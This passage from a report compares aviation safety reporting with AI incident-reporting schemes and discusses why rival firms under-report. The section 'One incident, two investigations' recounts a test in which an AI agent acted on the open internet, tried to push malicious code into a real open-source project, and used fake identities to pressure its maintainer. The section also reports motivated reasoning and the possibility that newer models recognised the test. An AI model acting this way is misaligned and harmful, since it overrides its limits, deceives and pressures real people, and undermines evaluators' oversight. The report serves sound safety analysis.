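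| **Outcome** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Near misses** | No | A few kinds | Yes, if someone has published an account |

Neither official form has a field for the other developer's system. The Incident Database lists both systems, but neither company had to supply or check the information.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, had started a similar programme in 1975, but it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could ground them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of mistakes they make or see. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details before they remove the names and return the identifying part of the form. They put many of the anonymous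 reports into a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards.

The FAA also encourages pilots to report by normally waiving the penalty if they break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received around two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the system but doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is.

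In a second system, an FAA programme called ASIAS, airlines have pooled their own flight recordings and crew reports since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the combined figures but can't look up a named rival, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

US airlines, manufacturers and regulators study accidents together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Competing firms studied failures together during that decade, but new aircraft and new rules contributed to the fall. ASIAS could hardly have contributed, since it began only a year before the period ended.

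After an aircraft crash, a separate body investigates. Under international rules, its only aim is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets the airline and the manufacturers take part because they know the equipment, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. Federal law bars the use of the Board's report in lawsuits for damages. Claimants have to prove fault themselves, but they can use the facts that the investigators collected.

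One such investigation dealt with a failure very like the "confirmed" order. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance devices issued instructions for the cargo crew to descend and the passenger crew to climb. A controller who didn't know this told the passenger crew to descend. The cargo crew followed its device and the passenger crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed their devices or both had followed the controller. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way 17 months earlier. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow the device, giving every airline the same public norm.

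Aviation has advantages that developers of trading agents lack. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so each airline gains when its rivals are safe. The law requires flight recorders, and nobody can pass off a crash as an ordinary commercial dispute. Many people who report incidents to NASA are reporting their own mistakes, whereas an engineer at Firm B who reported a fault in its agent would be disclosing her employer's secrets.

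### What the AI schemes collect

As of December 2026, several schemes collect AI incidents or soon will, but only one of them exists so that competing developers can inform each other:

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Do rivals see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Companies that NHTSA has named | NHTSA | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Not routinely |
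| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | New York State | Not routinely |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms | One another | Members only |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Its editors | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software gathers news stories | The public | Yes |

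The US crash-reporting order is the most developed scheme. Truck Driver News reports that the order binds only companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, and that in May 2026 the agency asked to continue the scheme for three more years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that mandatory reporting remains essential to NHTSA's safety work. Serve would probably not have had to report the West Hollywood collision, because the order covers motor vehicles, not delivery robots.

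If two companies' cars collide, both companies may have to report the crash. NHTSA warns that different companies sometimes report different values for the same crash. Conflicting reports make crashes harder to count, but they help with attribution because they record where the companies disagree.

Redactions are a bigger problem, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the narrative as confidential business information. For example, only the narrative showed that a passenger's door had caused the contact between two Waymos in Mesa. The order also doesn't require companies to report mileage, so a company with many reported crashes may simply drive more.

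The European duty is broader but hasn't started. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must quickly report any serious incident to the national authority that polices the market for such products, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the fields listed in the Act. These include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. A purchasing agent would normally be in neither group. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious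 incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes of Article 73, which include early warning for authorities and timely corrective measures. In a joint failure, a national authority could serve both purposes by passing one provider's report to the other, but the reporting duty only requires providers to send their reports to the authority.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. Both laws are meant for disasters. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe, so two agents could misread each other's orders for years without triggering a report.

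The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities that could affect public safety or national security. This comes closest to what the airlines do, since rivals learn directly from one another. But a spoiled shipment is far less serious than the dangers the agreement covers, and a start-up outside the Forum would not receive the information.

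The two public collections depend largely on journalists, who rarely write about failed orders. But once the Incident Database lists an incident, people can add "variants" with the same causes, harms and AI system, and these don't need outside coverage. If a newspaper reported one "confirmed" failure, other sellers could add theirs, and the database might then show that the failure was common.

### One incident, two investigations

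In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing seven models on a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, including 10 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

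The Mythos 5 incident was mainly a failure of Anthropic's agent in a test built by AISI, and the two organisations aren't competitors. But each held evidence that the other needed, because AISI knew the test environment and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the terms on which they worked. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The two organisations discussed their findings and published separate analyses on 23 October.

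AISI and Anthropic both attributed part of the failure to the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs it had also mistakenly told the agent that the intended solution was off limits, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the evaluation in real time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes the internet access and the missing safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic judged that the faulty instructions made the model's overreach somewhat less serious, because it had tried permitted methods first and they could hardly have worked. Anthropic did not excuse the deception on those grounds and called it severe. AISI pointed out that the model had misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions.

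Both also found fault with the model, but they tested it differently. Järviniemi and colleagues took the worst run at the point where the model was about to submit its code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. When explicitly told not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often invalid, and the invalid ones always supported continuing the attack, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

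Anthropic replayed the run from different points. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if the transcript made clear that the developers were real.

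Information about real people prevented most attacks in Anthropic's early replays but none in AISI's samples. Timing probably explains the difference, because AISI intervened late and Anthropic's late replays gave nearly the same result as AISI's. Together, the two studies suggest that such information has to reach the model before it commits to a plan, which is more useful for correcting the behavior than either study's result alone.

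Sharing transcripts did not settle the organisations' disagreement about why newer models behave better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models had recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also did not know how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so they could offer only indirect evidence for their view that training had favoured finishing the task over reasoning well.

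AISI has shared its transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which covers other incidents, goes further and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with the investigators. An investigation of two rival developers would need a similar agreement, because neither would let the other interview its engineers.

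Agents also interacted with each other during the incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. A report on any single run would not have shown this interaction, so reports need a way to refer to each other.

AISI and Anthropic were both open about their own part in the failure. Neither was claiming damages from the other, and openness was good for both their reputations. Firms A and B would have less reason to be open, because each admission could cost them money.

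### What keeps firms from reporting

**Lawsuits.** A grower suing Firm B would want to see its incident reports, which might prove that the firm knew the word was ambiguous. A court can order Firm B to produce them, so its lawyers will advise it to write down as little as possible. The law could follow the aviation model and protect the firm's analysis while leaving the logs open to claimants, but the grower would then lose the plainest evidence that the mismatch was foreseeable. The protection could lapse if the firm didn't fix a known fault within a few months, which would at least stop it from reporting a problem and then ignoring it.

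Trading agents' logs contain prices, and rivals that exchange current prices risk breaking competition law. American regulators used to treat some exchanges of price data in health care as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed, none supplying more than a quarter of the data. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, but a pool of incident reports could follow the same design and leave out the prices. Combining firms' data hides which agents clashed, so a neutral analyst would have to see the results for each pair of firms and give each firm only the results that involve it.

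Firm B can disclose that its agent ships when it reads "confirmed" without revealing trade secrets such as its other rules or its instructions to the model. Any buyer could discover the shipping rule by placing an order. This limited disclosure is enough to explain a mismatched word, but not a fault like the one in Talos, the driverless Land Rover, where the log made sense only to someone who knew the speed threshold.

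Customers' privacy is easier to protect, since a report can use placeholders for names and addresses. But an investigator who removes every identifying detail may be unable to ask follow-up questions. NASA accepts this limitation, so its analysts have to make any follow-up calls before they return the identifying part of the form.

Sharing incident data can hurt a firm's reputation, because a firm that reports every failure looks worse than one that reports few. A data pool can keep firms' names confidential, but then customers can't use it to avoid the agent that fails most often. A regulator could instead require every firm to report both its failures and its completed deals, so that the public can compare failure rates. The regulator would need the power to check these reports, which would also reveal how much business each firm does.

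**Free-riding** is a problem even for firms with nothing to hide. Suppose each of ten firms would have to spend $5,000 a year to write up its failures, and each firm's reports would be worth $1,000 a year to every other firm. A firm's reports would then be worth $9,000 to the others and nothing to itself, so no firm would write any. One remedy is to let only contributors read the pooled reports. If all the others contribute, a firm gets $9,000 of information for $5,000. If only four others do, it gets $4,000 of information and is better off leaving. Such a pool can sustain itself with seven or more members, but somebody has to subsidise it until it reaches that size. The rule also shuts out start-ups that can't afford to contribute, though they may need the warnings most. Reid and colleagues also expect to find gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

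Another remedy is to reward each reporter directly, as the FAA does with its waiver. In the earlier example, a marketplace charged both firms $80,000 for each failure, which was enough to make both take care. It could raise the charge to $100,000 and refund $20,000 to any firm that filed a full report. If it instead kept the charge at $80,000 and refunded $20,000 from that, a firm that expected to pay only $60,000 would no longer take care if the other firm was careless. Raising the charge still wouldn't reward firms for reporting failures that the marketplace doesn't already know about, since admitting one would cost a firm $80,000 even after the refund. The marketplace should therefore charge nothing for near misses, because firms won't report them otherwise.
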